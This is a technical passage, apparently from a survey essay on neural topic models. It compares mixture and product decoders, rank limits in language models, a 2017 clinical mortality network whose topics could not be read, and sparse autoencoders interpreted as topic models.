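Step 2 uses normal numbers because gradients pass easily through a shifted and scaled normal variable but not through a Dirichlet draw. Srivastava and Sutton therefore replaced the Dirichlet prior with a logistic-normal prior, the distribution of softmax applied to normal variables. To imitate a symmetric Dirichlet with parameter α, these variables have mean zero and variance (K − 1)/(αK). With 50 topics and α = 0.02, the variance is 49. The standard deviation is then 7, which spreads the variables so far apart that one or two topics usually get most of the weight. A variance of 1 would correspond to α of about 1, where documents spread over many topics.

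ProdLDA changes one line of the code, in step 3, to apply softmax after combining the topics instead of before. Srivastava and Sutton said they did this because a mixture can't be sharper than its components, which they thought could produce poor topics. They compared the models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Their main measure was coherence, an automatic stand-in for human judgement that scores how often a topic's top words occur together. The comparison included the neural variational document model (NVDM), an earlier softmax decoder whose latent vector is an unconstrained Gaussian.

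| Model | Coherence, 50 topics | Coherence, 200 topics | Perplexity, 50 topics | Perplexity, 200 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProdLDA | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1172 | 1168 |
| LDA, AVITM | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1059 | 1128 |
| LDA, variational updates | 0.11 | 0.06 | 1046 | 1195 |
| LDA, collapsed Gibbs | 0.17 | 0.14 | 728 | 688 |
| NVDM | 0.08 | 0.06 | 837 | 884 |

ProdLDA has the most coherent topics and nearly the worst perplexity. It also had the highest coherence on RCV1, a collection of 800,000 news stories, scoring 0.14 with 50 topics, compared with 0.07 for LDA with AVITM and 0.04 for LDA with Gibbs sampling. The perplexities provide no evidence that a product predicts words better than an average, though they aren't fully comparable because the variational methods compute theirs from a lower bound on the likelihood.

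The product decoder doesn't account for all of the coherence either. ProdLDA's coherence on 20 Newsgroups dropped from 0.24 to 0.08, the same as NVDM's, when a standard Gaussian prior replaced the approximate Dirichlet. Srivastava and Sutton also mention in a footnote that "whitening" the topic matrix markedly improved the coherence of LDA under AVITM. So the comparison shows that a product decoder with a sparse prior and careful training can give readable word lists, but not how much an averaging decoder would gain from the same amount of tuning.

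The careful training was needed to avoid a failure called component collapse. ProdLDA's coherence was 0.016 when it was trained with the approximate Dirichlet prior but a low learning rate and no batch normalisation. When LDA under AVITM collapsed, all its topics were nearly identical, with top words such as *write*, *article*, *get*, *thanks*, *like* and *anyone*.

*Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines* (2018) explains how this happens. Early in training, the encoder can reduce the divergence term in step 4 by outputting the prior for every document. A coordinate set to the prior carries only random noise, with no information about the document. The decoder then shrinks the weights attached to that coordinate to keep the noise out of its predictions, and with small weights the coordinate has little chance of becoming useful later. Srivastava and Sutton prevented this with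 a high learning rate, high momentum and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. They also randomly dropped entries of θ, which forces the network to use more topics.

The main benefit at the time was speed. AVITM fit LDA to 20 Newsgroups in 46 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for the standard variational method. On RCV1, AVITM took less than an hour and a half, while the standard method had not finished after 24 hours.

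### What later neural topic models changed

Product decoders became the norm. In *A Survey on Neural Topic Models*, Wu, Nguyen and Luu (2024) present softmax(βθ) as the decoder of the basic neural topic model, even though they define the columns of β as word distributions. They also observe that some models normalise β over words, some over topics, and some not at all. When β is normalised over topics, its entries show which topics a word is most associated with, rather than which words are most probable under a topic. One should therefore check how β is normalised before printing top words.

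Batch normalisation causes a related problem. If the decoder includes it, the decoder is no longer exactly softmax(βθ), and the printed β alone doesn't determine the word probabilities. To get accurate word probabilities from ProdLDA, *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) replaced the decoder's batch normalisation with a bias for each word, initialised to the log of the word's corpus frequency. An earlier model, SCHOLAR, also used background frequencies. According to *Self-Supervised Learning for Neural Topic Models with Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2025), this improved its topics because common words no longer appeared in all of them. With such a bias, each topic's scores describe departures from ordinary usage. In a document entirely about one topic, a score of 0.7 roughly doubles a word's frequency and a score of zero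 leaves it unchanged, apart from the softmax's normalisation.

The embedded topic model went back to averaging. Dieng, Ruiz and Blei (2019), in *Topic Modeling in Embedding Spaces*, represent each word v by a vector ρ_v, called an embedding, and each topic k by a vector a_k in the same space. The topic's word distribution is

β_kv = exp(ρ_v · a_k) / Σ_u exp(ρ_u · a_k),

and the document's word distribution is Σ_k θ_k β_k, as in LDA. Softmax acts inside each topic, and averaging acts between topics. A topic therefore gives similar probabilities to words with similar embeddings, even if some of them are rare in the corpus. When the embeddings come from another source, the model can even assign a topic probability to a word that never occurs in the corpus.

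Dieng and colleagues compared the embedded topic model with LDA, with NVDM, and with a version of NVDM whose latent vector is restricted to the simplex. This last model has a product decoder much like ProdLDA's. They state that neither version of NVDM has weights that can be interpreted as word distributions that mix to form documents. Yet some of the word lists from the simplex version are easy to read. On 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, one list was *concerto*, *solos*, *sonata*, *melodies* and *soloist*, and another was *innings*, *scored*, *inning*, *scoreless* and *shutout*. LDA's most used topic on the same articles was *time*, *day*, *back*, *good* and *long*. A label such as "classical music" would suit the first list, but the topic's weight in a document wouldn't be the share of its words that are about classical music.

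Dieng and colleagues tested prediction by estimating θ from the first half of each test document and scoring the second half. NVDM predicted best on the *New York Times*, but its topics were far worse than the other models' by the paper's measure of topic quality. LDA predicted worst in almost all settings, and the embedded topic model predicted at least as well as the simplex version of NVDM. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to LDA, because both of its Dirichlet parameters were set to 1. With vocabularies of up to 212,237 words, η = 1 flattens a topic considerably unless it has many tokens assigned to it.

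In another test, stop words were left in the text. The embedded topic model with pre-fitted embeddings put them in a few topics of their own, whereas LDA and the simplex version of NVDM had them in almost every topic. When the top 25 words of every topic were pooled, 22% were distinct for the embedded topic model, 14% for LDA and 11% for the simplex NVDM.

Collapse also occurred in a later embedding-based model. *Effective Neural Topic Modeling with Embedding Clustering Regularization* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows five topics that this model found in film reviews. All five contain *just* and *come*, and most of the other words are equally uninformative. Wu, Dong and colleagues argue that a few frequent words account for most of the text, so training a model to reproduce the text pulls all its topic vectors towards the vectors of those words. This mechanism differs from the one in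 AVITM, where the encoder stops using a coordinate.

ECRTM adds a penalty that treats topic vectors as the centres of clusters of words. Each word has to be close to the centre of its cluster, and every cluster must have the same total weight, so no topic can be left without words. This separates the topics, but a model that must divide the vocabulary into K clusters of equal weight will produce K distinct topics whether or not the collection has them, so their distinctness is weak evidence that they are real. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) still used ProdLDA, the embedded topic model and ECRTM as baselines.

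### Which matrix has low rank

The order of averaging and softmax also determines which collections of documents a decoder can represent. A mixture decoder produces the M × V table of word probabilities as P = ΘB, where Θ has K columns, so the rank of P (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most K.

For a softmax decoder with a latent vector of width d, write H for the matrix of latent vectors and W for the weights. The scores, or logits, are the entries of HWᵀ, which has rank at most d. The log-probability of word w given h is

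log p(w|h) = W_w · h − log Z(h),

where Z(h) is the denominator of the softmax. Since log Z(h) is the same for every word, subtracting it shifts a whole row by a constant, and this can raise the rank by at most one. The matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

Neither limit applies to the other matrix, because taking logarithms doesn't preserve rank. Take four documents in the four-word example, with sport shares of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0:

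| Decoder | Rank of the probabilities | Rank of the log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 2 | 4 |
| Product of A and B | 4 | 3 |

With four words, the rank can be at most 4. The averages lie on the line segment between A and B in the simplex, while the products lie on a curve that leaves that segment.

A mixture decoder with K topics can predict at most K different words with a probability above one half, however many documents or contexts there are. If the average over topics gives a word more than half the probability, at least one topic must do so too, and each topic can do this for only one word. This limit is severe for next-word prediction because language models need to predict thousands of different words confidently, such as *Angeles* after *Los*.

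Even a softmax decoder of width two avoids this limit. If the words' weight vectors lie at different points on a circle, pointing h at one word's vector makes that word the likeliest, and lengthening h brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the likeliest next word its correct probability to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. The limit of d + 1 restricts how the remaining probability is divided among the other words.

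### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, argued that this restriction limits language models. If the matrix of true next-word log-probabilities over all contexts has rank greater than d + 1, a softmax decoder of width d must be wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network before it. They supposed that the true matrix has a very high rank because the next word depends on context in many ways. For example, *North* is often followed by *Korea* in an article about international politics but rarely in a textbook on US history. They could not prove this because the true probabilities are unknown.

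Their remedy was the mixture of softmaxes,

p(w|c) = Σ_k π_k(c) softmax(W h_k(c))_w,

where c is the context. The network computes K mixture weights π_k(c) and K vectors h_k(c), turns each vector into a word distribution, and averages the distributions. If the vectors h_k were the same in every context, this would be the embedded topic model's decoder, and the rank of the probabilities would be at most K. Because the vectors vary, this limit disappears, and with it any fixed word distribution that one could print as topic k. Yang and colleagues compare the choice of k to the choice of a topic, but component 3 can favour sport in one sentence and punctuation in the next.

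As a control, they tested a network with the same structure that averages before the softmax. Such an average of vectors is just another vector, so the rank limit remains. On Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they obtained:

| Output stage | Width | Measured rank of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 400 |
| Average before softmax | 280 | 280 |
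| Average after softmax | 280 | 9,981 |

In a separate comparison, averaging after the softmax gave a test perplexity of 55.97, while averaging before it, in a network with the same number of parameters, gave 57.55. A single softmax gave 58.95 with the training settings from earlier work on that network, and 74.86 with the settings used for the mixture of softmaxes. On a second dataset, WikiText-2, averaging before the softmax was slightly worse than not averaging at all. Adding softmaxes to the mixture at first raised the rank and lowered perplexity, from 6,467 and 58.62 with three softmaxes to 9,981 and 55.97 with fifteen. The mixture did not help in character-level models, whose vocabulary is too small for the limit on rank to matter. These results support the view that the bottleneck made the word-level models less accurate. Removing it made training take two to three times as long.

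*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) nevertheless still describes the single softmax as the standard way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). One reason may be that today's models are much wider, and another may be that real text doesn't need such a high rank. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) took a sample of contexts, counted which tokens follow each one in the training data, and searched for the logits of rank 2,560 that best fitted these counts. This is the rank available to the 2.8-billion-parameter model it studied. These logits fitted the counts more closely than the model's own predictions did, so the model wasn't making full use of its available rank. It is an open question whether this would hold for a much larger sample of contexts.

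Godey and Artzi think the greater problem arises during training. The error signal has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and it must pass backwards through the output layer to reach the rest of the network. They found that GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and other models lose 95–99% of the signal's size in this step. They also trained eight models with the same 4,096-wide network but output layers that ranged in rank from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank one reached after 11 billion. A mixture of softmaxes wouldn't solve this problem, because its error signal has to pass back into a vector of the same width.

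The output layer fails the first three questions on the checklist for someone looking for topics. Even the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, because rotating the latent space leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Low rank across whole continuations

The limit of d + 1 applies only to the next token. Over longer text, a language model computes a new latent vector after every token, and nothing in its output layer forces the results to be simple. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) tested whether they are simple anyway. They built a matrix with a row for each "history", the opening part of a text, and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the history and continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens.

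The matrix covered up to 10,000 histories and as many continuations, mostly from Wikipedia. To keep it manageable, it included only the 50 likeliest tokens for each continuation. In a range of open models, the singular values fell approximately as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, which has seven billion parameters, and about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training. The low-rank structure therefore comes from training, not the architecture.

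If the singular values follow a power law with an exponent above one half, their squares have a finite sum, so some fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes. With an exponent below one half, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. In a matrix with 10,000 rows, the first 500 directions would account for about 76% of the sum of squared singular values if the exponent were exactly 0.536, and 42% if it were 0.374. Because 0.536 is only just above one half, capturing 90% of that sum in an infinitely large matrix would still take tens of trillions of directions if the power law continued indefinitely.

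Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, repeated the measurement on OLMo2-1b with 4,000 histories and continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average error of the best approximation fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, and the errors were nearly the same in smaller parts of the matrix. At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces the error by about 37%, and halving the error takes a thousandfold increase in rank. So the matrices are much closer to low rank than expected by chance, but a short list of directions still leaves out a lot of what they contain.

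In a matrix of exactly rank r, one can choose r histories whose rows form a basis and write every other row as a linear combination of them. This resembles a topic model with the basis histories as topics and the coefficients as proportions, except that the coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. They also combine logits, so they act as exponents on probabilities.

The four-word example shows the consequence when topic A has a coefficient of 1.5 and topic B has a coefficient of −0.5. Combining their log-probabilities with these coefficients and applying softmax gives (0.758, 0.225, 0.001, 0.016), a valid word distribution that favours *goal* more than either topic does. Averaging the topics' probabilities with the same coefficients gives (0.74, 0.52, −0.22, −0.04), which isn't a distribution because it has negative entries. The coefficient of −0.5 makes the text less like politics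 than topic A is, rather than giving the proportion of words about politics, which can't be negative.

The choice of basis is also arbitrary, because any r histories with linearly independent rows would work equally well. A different set would give every text different coefficients, some with different signs. Each basis history is a piece of text with its own style, subject and syntax, and its row contains the model's predictions after thousands of continuations. Low logit rank is therefore evidence that a model's predictions vary in fewer ways than they could, but it doesn't provide directions that a person can name.

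## A decoder modelled on PLSI whose topics could not be read

In *Combining LSTM and Latent Topic Modeling for Mortality Prediction*, Jo, Lee and Palaskar (2017) tried to build a neural network that would predict deaths in intensive care and explain its predictions with topics. They likened its decoder to PLSI. The network predicted deaths better than one that used LDA topics, but its own topics were unreadable. It was a course project with little time for follow-up, and the cause is still uncertain.

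### Predicting death from clinical notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at one large hospital. Jo and colleagues used the notes of 36,218 adult patients but left out discharge summaries, which state the outcome. They divided each stay into 12-hour periods and joined the notes from each period into one document. The median stay had 13 periods, the median document had 113 words, and the vocabulary had 83,176 words.

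An encoder turned each document's word frequencies into 50 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence and carries information from one step to the next, used these numbers to predict whether the patient would die. For comparison, Jo and colleagues gave an LSTM the topic proportions from a 50-topic LDA model they had fitted beforehand.

They built three versions of their own network. The simplest had only the encoder and the LSTM. Another added a decoder, a single layer that multiplied the 50 numbers by a weight matrix and applied softmax to rebuild the document's word frequencies. The most elaborate put an extra layer, the "transcoder", in front of the decoder, so that the LSTM and the decoder no longer had to share one latent vector. Its training minimised

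Σ_t [ prediction loss + λ₁ × reconstruction loss + λ₂ ‖ẑ_t‖₁ ] + λ₃ ‖W‖₁,

where ẑ_t is the vector that enters the decoder in period t, W is the decoder's weight matrix, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The last two terms were meant to imitate LDA's preference for few topics per document and few words per topic.

Jo and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On average, the encoder-only network had a higher AUC than the LSTM that used LDA topics, by about 0.04 for deaths in hospital, 0.02 for deaths within 30 days of discharge and 0.07 for deaths within a year.

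### The top words

To read the topics, Jo and colleagues picked five of the 50 units at random from each network and listed the ten words with the largest weights. The table has a few words from two units of each model:

| Model | One unit | Another unit |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | *insulin*, *blood*, *diabetes* | *balance*, *mobility*, *stand* |
| Encoder only | *evenign*, *ecxema*, *sternotony* | *merry*, *godchild*, *killed* |
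| Encoder and decoder | *sunburn*, *infrahilar*, *peppermint* | *kerly*, *programming*, *placeemrnt* |
| With transcoder | *recomendations*, *odorous*, *doxazosin* | *relaxation*, *mahogany*, *atelelectasis* |

LDA's lists are about diabetes and about how well a patient can move. The other lists are mostly typos and rare terms. Jo and colleagues thought the decoder's words were somewhat more frequent than the encoder's, but still found the topics very hard to interpret. They acknowledge that a reader with more time and medical knowledge might find some order in the topics.

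The latent vectors as a whole looked better than the individual units. In two-dimensional plots, documents that were close together under LDA were also fairly close together in the network with a decoder, but more scattered in the encoder-only network. This is a judgement by eye, but it is compatible with the word lists, because distances between documents depend on all 50 numbers and can be meaningful even when no single number is.

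### Where the decoder differs from PLSI

Jo and colleagues compare their decoder to the formula p(w|d) = Σ_z p(w|z) p(z|d), but they identify p(w|z) with the decoder's input and p(z|d) with its weights, which is backwards. The input changes from document to document, so it corresponds to p(z|d), and the weights correspond to p(w|z). The mistake probably did no harm, because they correctly ranked words by the weights.

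The decoder differs from PLSI on most of the questions in the previous section's checklist. Its latent vector is the output of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries are non-negative but can have any total, so they aren't proportions. The total also affects the word probabilities. If the scores are the log-probabilities of the sport and politics topics from the four-word example, a latent vector of (0.7, 0.3) gives *match* a probability of 0.39, and (7, 3) gives it 0.94. Dividing the vector by its total afterwards would hide this difference.

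The network also adds up scores before applying softmax, so the decoder isn't a mixture. As in any product decoder, a low score in one unit can cancel a high score in another. In PLSI, a topic's top words are words it produces often, whereas ranking by unnormalised weights may put a rare word at the top of the list.

The order of softmax and addition can't be the whole explanation, because ProdLDA uses the same order and has readable topics. But ProdLDA also has a sparse prior, which this network lacked, and Srivastava and Sutton used vocabularies of at most 10,000 words. Jo and colleagues' vocabulary was more than eight times as large. They kept any word that was among the 500 most distinctive for at least one training patient. Their measure of distinctiveness favours words that are rare elsewhere, so a typo that occurs in one patient's notes scores highly.

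### How little the words counted in training

Jo and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest AUC on validation data, a criterion that did not favour readable topics. The chosen settings were λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 1. These gave reconstruction the lowest weight they tried and removed the sparsity penalty on the topic vector. They had found that this penalty lowered the AUC.

The decoder may have learned very little. This and the rest of the diagnosis are inferences from the published formula and settings, because Jo and colleagues report neither the reconstruction loss nor the size of the weights. A decoder that gives all 83,176 words the same probability has a loss of ln 83,176 = 11.3 per word. Multiplied by 0.01, that is 0.11 per period, so even perfect reconstruction could lower the loss by no more than 0.11. Going from a 50% prediction of death to a perfect one lowers it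 by 0.69.

The penalty on the decoder's weights makes the imbalance worse. Over 13 periods, the decoder can lower the reconstruction loss by at most about 1.5 in total. With λ₃ = 1, the penalty equals the sum of the absolute values of all 4.2 million weights, so the weights can lower the total loss only if that sum is below 1.5. Tiny weights could still improve reconstruction if the latent values were very large, and with λ₂ = 0 nothing prevented that. Otherwise training would push nearly every weight to zero, and a list of the ten largest would be mostly noise. Most words in so large a vocabulary are rare or misspelled, so ten drawn at random would look much like the lists in the table. If the code averaged the penalty over the weights instead of summing it, this argument fails, though reconstruction would still have had little influence.

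Other text autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, have the opposite fault. Chen and Zaki (2017), in *KATE*, found that many hidden units had their strongest connections to the same few words, usually the most frequent ones. They attribute this to such connections being the easiest way to reconstruct the input well, and made the units more distinct by having them compete for each document. The decoder for the clinical notes should have favoured frequent words even more, because it had no bias terms and could represent a word's general frequency only through the units' weights. Its lists contain almost no common words, which suggests that it hardly learned to reconstruct the notes.

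The encoder's bad word lists need a separate explanation, because they were just as bad in the network without a decoder. The encoder multiplies each word's weight by the word's frequency in the document. Averaged over all the notes, a weight of 5 on a typo that makes up 0.01% of the text contributes 0.0005, while a weight of 0.5 on a word that makes up 5% contributes 0.025. Ranking by weight alone puts the typo first. A word that occurs in only one patient's notes can also have a large weight because it helps the encoder memorise that patient's outcome, or because training hardly moved the weight from its random starting value.

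### Noisy notes and single words

One explanation Jo and colleagues offer is that the documents were noisy, since each joined several notes that could be of very different types. LDA found readable topics in the same collection, which seems to count against this. However, they describe at least one of their LDA baselines as computing topics for each note separately, so LDA may not have been run on the joined documents.

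They also suggest that individual words predict death better than groups of words do, so training a network for prediction would not encourage it to form topics. The higher AUC fits this but doesn't establish it. Their encoder, unlike LDA, learned from the outcomes, which could give it an advantage whether or not topics are good predictors.

Other supervised models have combined accurate prediction with readable topics. Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, start from the reverse imbalance. When a model maximises the joint probability of a document's words and its single label, the words outnumber the label so heavily that the result is often indistinguishable from ignoring the label. They therefore minimise

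− log p(words) − λ log p(label | words),

with λ above 1. On film reviews and health records, this predicted about as well as a logistic regression on the individual words, with topics that they consider interpretable. In the same units, the settings of Jo and colleagues amount to a λ of about 11,300 for a document of 113 words, because their reconstruction loss is an average per word and has a weight of only 0.01.

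Ren, Kunes and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Prediction Focused Topic Models for Electronic Health Records*, found that topics from this method still contained many irrelevant words. They added a separate distribution for words that don't help prediction, and let each word belong either to it or to the topics. Usually only 10–20% of the vocabulary remained in the topics. For film reviews, the topic most associated with high ratings changed from *best*, *little* and *time* to *brilliant*, *rare* and *perfectly*, with almost no change in prediction error. On the records of 3,804 patients with autism, the extra distribution raised the AUC for predicting epilepsy from 0.70 to 0.75 and also improved coherence. So words that individually predict an outcome can also form a coherent topic, at least on these tasks.

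A neural model can do this for survival too. In *Neural Topic Models with Survival Supervision*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2020) trained topics together with a standard survival model on seven sets of patients. Their latent vector is on the simplex, but their decoder also adds scores and then applies softmax. For cancer patients, one topic combined old age, several illnesses and low sodium, and predicted shorter survival. The model ranked patients by survival about as well as the standard method without topics. But the cancer data had only 13 clinical features, so it avoided the problems that rare words and typos cause in free text.

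More recent work on coded hospital records gives mixed evidence on whether single items predict better than learned features. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used records from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths. On MIMIC-IV, simple event counts had an AUC of 0.864 and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had 0.836. On another database, the SAE features did better, with 0.871 against 0.827. With records from the whole stay, the SAE features' AUC rose above 0.99 on both databases, because events such as the withdrawal of treatment reveal the outcome. The notes in the 2017 study probably contained similar clues. A phrase about comfort care may be enough to predict a death, and an LDA model with 50 topics may have no topic for it. Individual words would then predict better than topics for a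 reason that has little to do with the patient's illness.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Jo and colleagues proposed one control but did not run it, which was to fit PLSI to the same data. It belongs near the top of any list of follow-up experiments:

1. Measure the existing decoder's perplexity and the size of its weights. A perplexity close to 83,176 would mean that it had learned almost nothing about the words.
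2. Fit PLSI, and LDA as well, to the joined documents with the full vocabulary. Unreadable topics would implicate the documents or the vocabulary. Readable ones would implicate the network or its training.
3. Rank the same weights differently, which needs no new training. For the encoder, multiply each weight by the word's average frequency. For the decoder, switch off one unit at a time and list the words whose predicted probability falls most. If readable lists appear, the old ranking was hiding them.
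4. Raise λ₁ to 1 or 10 and set λ₃ to zero, then train once more without the prediction loss. If the topics are readable only without that loss, the prediction task is what displaces them.
5. Put the latent vector on the simplex, and in a separate run also apply softmax to each topic before averaging. Changing both at once would not show which one mattered.
6. Correct the spelling and keep only the 10,000 most frequent words, with everything else unchanged.
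7. Compare a logistic regression on individual words with a supervised topic model, using the same patients and only the first 48 hours of notes. This tests whether single words really predict better.

The ranking in step 3 needs some care, because a ranking can also favour common words too much. Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, score a word by

r = λ log β_kw + (1 − λ) log( β_kw / p_w ),

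where p_w is the word's frequency in the whole collection. At λ = 1 this ranks words by probability. At λ = 0 it ranks them by how much more frequent they are in the topic than elsewhere, which can put very rare words first. Sievert and Shirley asked 29 colleagues to match five-word lists from an LDA model to the right newsgroup out of three. For topics of middling difficulty, they estimated 53% correct answers near λ = 0, 63% near λ = 1 and 70% at the best value, about 0.6. A poor choice of ranking can therefore make a sound topic harder to recognise.

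One can also interpret a unit by reading the passages where it is most active, instead of ranking words. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* for SAE features in a network that predicts death after discharge. They had a language model label each feature from its ten strongest passages. Features labelled as palliative care raised the predicted risk, and features labelled as walking independently lowered it. Clinicians have not yet checked the labels. Applying the same procedure to the 50 units from 2017 could show whether a unit with *peppermint* and *sunburn* at the top of its word list still responds to one recognisable kind of note.

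## Sparse autoencoders read as topic models

Jo and colleagues compressed each set of clinical notes into 50 numbers and could not interpret them individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead expands a network's internal vector into thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each non-zero number will have a clear meaning. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that these numbers behave like topic proportions. They extend LDA from words to vectors and derive the standard SAE training loss from the extended model.

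### How an SAE works

Let x be a vector of d numbers from a trained network, such as a language model's activations at one token or the embedding of a whole document. The encoder computes

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

a list of K activations, where K is larger than d. Because of the ReLU, no activation is negative. The decoder is linear:

x̂ = W a + b_dec.

Each column of W is a direction with d entries, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by their activations. Training minimises

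‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k a_k,

which is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the activations.

For example, suppose x = (2.5, 3.1) and there are three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can reconstruct x exactly, with activations 2.5 and 3.1. The third alone, with an activation of 3.98, gives (2.39, 3.18), a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.56 and the approximate one a loss of 0.42, so the penalty makes training favour the approximate reconstruction, which uses one feature instead of two. This is why, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains, SAEs in practice never reconstruct their input perfectly.

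Some SAEs don't use an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs fix the number of active features. *LangFIR* (2026) describes JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 were active on an average token.

To compare this with LDA, let s be the sum of the activations and θ = a/s. Then θ is on the simplex, and the reconstruction, apart from the bias, is sWθ. In LDA, the expected word frequencies of a document are βᵀθ. Both decoders take a weighted sum of fixed vectors with no softmax afterwards, so in this respect an SAE is closer to LDA than ProdLDA is. But the rows of β are word distributions, whereas the columns of W are directions in a network's activation space and can have negative entries.

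### The continuous topic model

Girrbach and Akata turn this resemblance into a generative model for embeddings. It follows LDA step by step:

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Topic proportions | θ from a Dirichlet | θ from a Dirichlet |
| Number of draws | N words, from a Poisson | N contributions, from a Poisson |
| Topic of each draw | z_n, according to θ | z_n, according to θ |
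| Content of each draw | a word from topic z_n | a direction from a Gaussian around μ_k, where k = z_n, times a strength from a Gamma distribution |
| Observed data | the word counts | the sum of all contributions, plus Gaussian noise |
| Mean given θ | βᵀθ, as frequencies | Wθ |

Column k of W is μ_k multiplied by the expected number of contributions and by the average strength of topic k. A contribution is meant to be the counterpart of a word, but contributions can't be observed separately as words in a text can, because an embedding is only their total.

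Getting from this model to an SAE takes three assumptions. There are very many contributions, each of them tiny, with strengths from a Gamma distribution that all topics share. Different topics contribute independently of one another. Finally, a topic's direction does not vary, so all its contributions point along μ_k. Let τ be the rate of the Gamma distribution, and let κ be its shape multiplied by the expected number of contributions. The derivation then goes as follows:

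1. The total strength of topic k in a document has a Gamma distribution with shape κθ_k and rate τ.
2. The total over all topics, s, has a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate τ. The topics' shares of this total follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθ_k, so on average they equal θ.
3. If κ is large, the shares are close to θ, and θ can replace them. The embedding is then D = sWθ plus noise, where the columns of W are now simply the μ_k.
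4. With a = sθ, the mean of the embedding is Wa, which is the SAE's decoder.

The negative logarithm of the posterior density of s and θ is, up to a constant,

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + τs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ_k (1 − α_k) log θ_k,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Setting κ = 1 and every α_k = 1 removes both logarithms. Since s is the sum of the activations, what remains is the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²τ. The activations that minimise it are a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable values given the embedding. The encoder approximates this minimum in a single pass.

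This makes the SAE closer to PLSI than to LDA. As explained earlier, LDA reduces to PLSI when the priors are uniform and only the most probable θ is kept, and both conditions hold in the derivation.

### Checking the derivation

The derivation assumes that κ is large in step 3 but later sets it to 1, which contradicts that assumption. Suppose a document has two topics with θ = (0.5, 0.5). With κ = 1, the actual shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, and in 41% of such documents one topic has more than 90% of the total strength. So θ is a poor substitute for the shares. Skipping the first two steps and assuming D = sWθ plus noise from the start avoids the problem, but then the many small "words" no longer justify the model.

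Another difficulty concerns the word "maximum". The peak of a probability density depends on the coordinates. If the side of a square is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, no side length is more probable than another, but the density of the square's area is highest at 1. The formula above is correct for the coordinates s and θ. An SAE outputs the activations a, however, and Girrbach and Akata write the final loss as a function of a. Changing coordinates from s and θ to a divides the density by s^(K−1). With α_k = 1, the penalty becomes

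τs + (K − κ) log s.

This is the plain L1 penalty only if κ = K. With κ = 1 and more than one topic, it decreases without bound as s approaches zero, so the most probable activations would all be zero for any embedding.

The case κ = K can be interpreted as giving every activation its own independent exponential distribution. But this doesn't justify step 3, because the average θ_k is 1/K, so the strength of a typical topic has a Gamma distribution with shape 1, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A much larger κ would bring the shares close to θ, but K − κ would then be negative and the penalty would reward larger activations. The paper's derivation has no term for the change of coordinates and doesn't justify moving from a large κ to κ = 1. The L1 loss is therefore a MAP estimate in one choice of coordinates under a simplified model, which is weaker than showing that an SAE is a topic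 model.

The uniform Dirichlet also fits SAEs badly. The SAEs in the paper's main experiments have 3,072 features. If θ is uniform on a simplex with that many topics, the largest proportion in a document averages 0.28%, so under the model every document contains thousands of topics. The zeros in an SAE's activations come from maximising the posterior, and a document drawn from the model would have no topic proportions equal to zero.

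An appendix to the paper treats TopK SAEs differently and avoids some of these problems. It puts a prior directly on the activations, which gives each topic a positive probability of being absent. Finding the most probable activations would require searching through all combinations of active topics. Girrbach and Akata instead let the encoder choose a fixed number of active features, and they treat the prior as constant. This approach models sparsity more realistically, but the SAE's final computation does not use the Dirichlet distribution.

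### What the likeness leaves out

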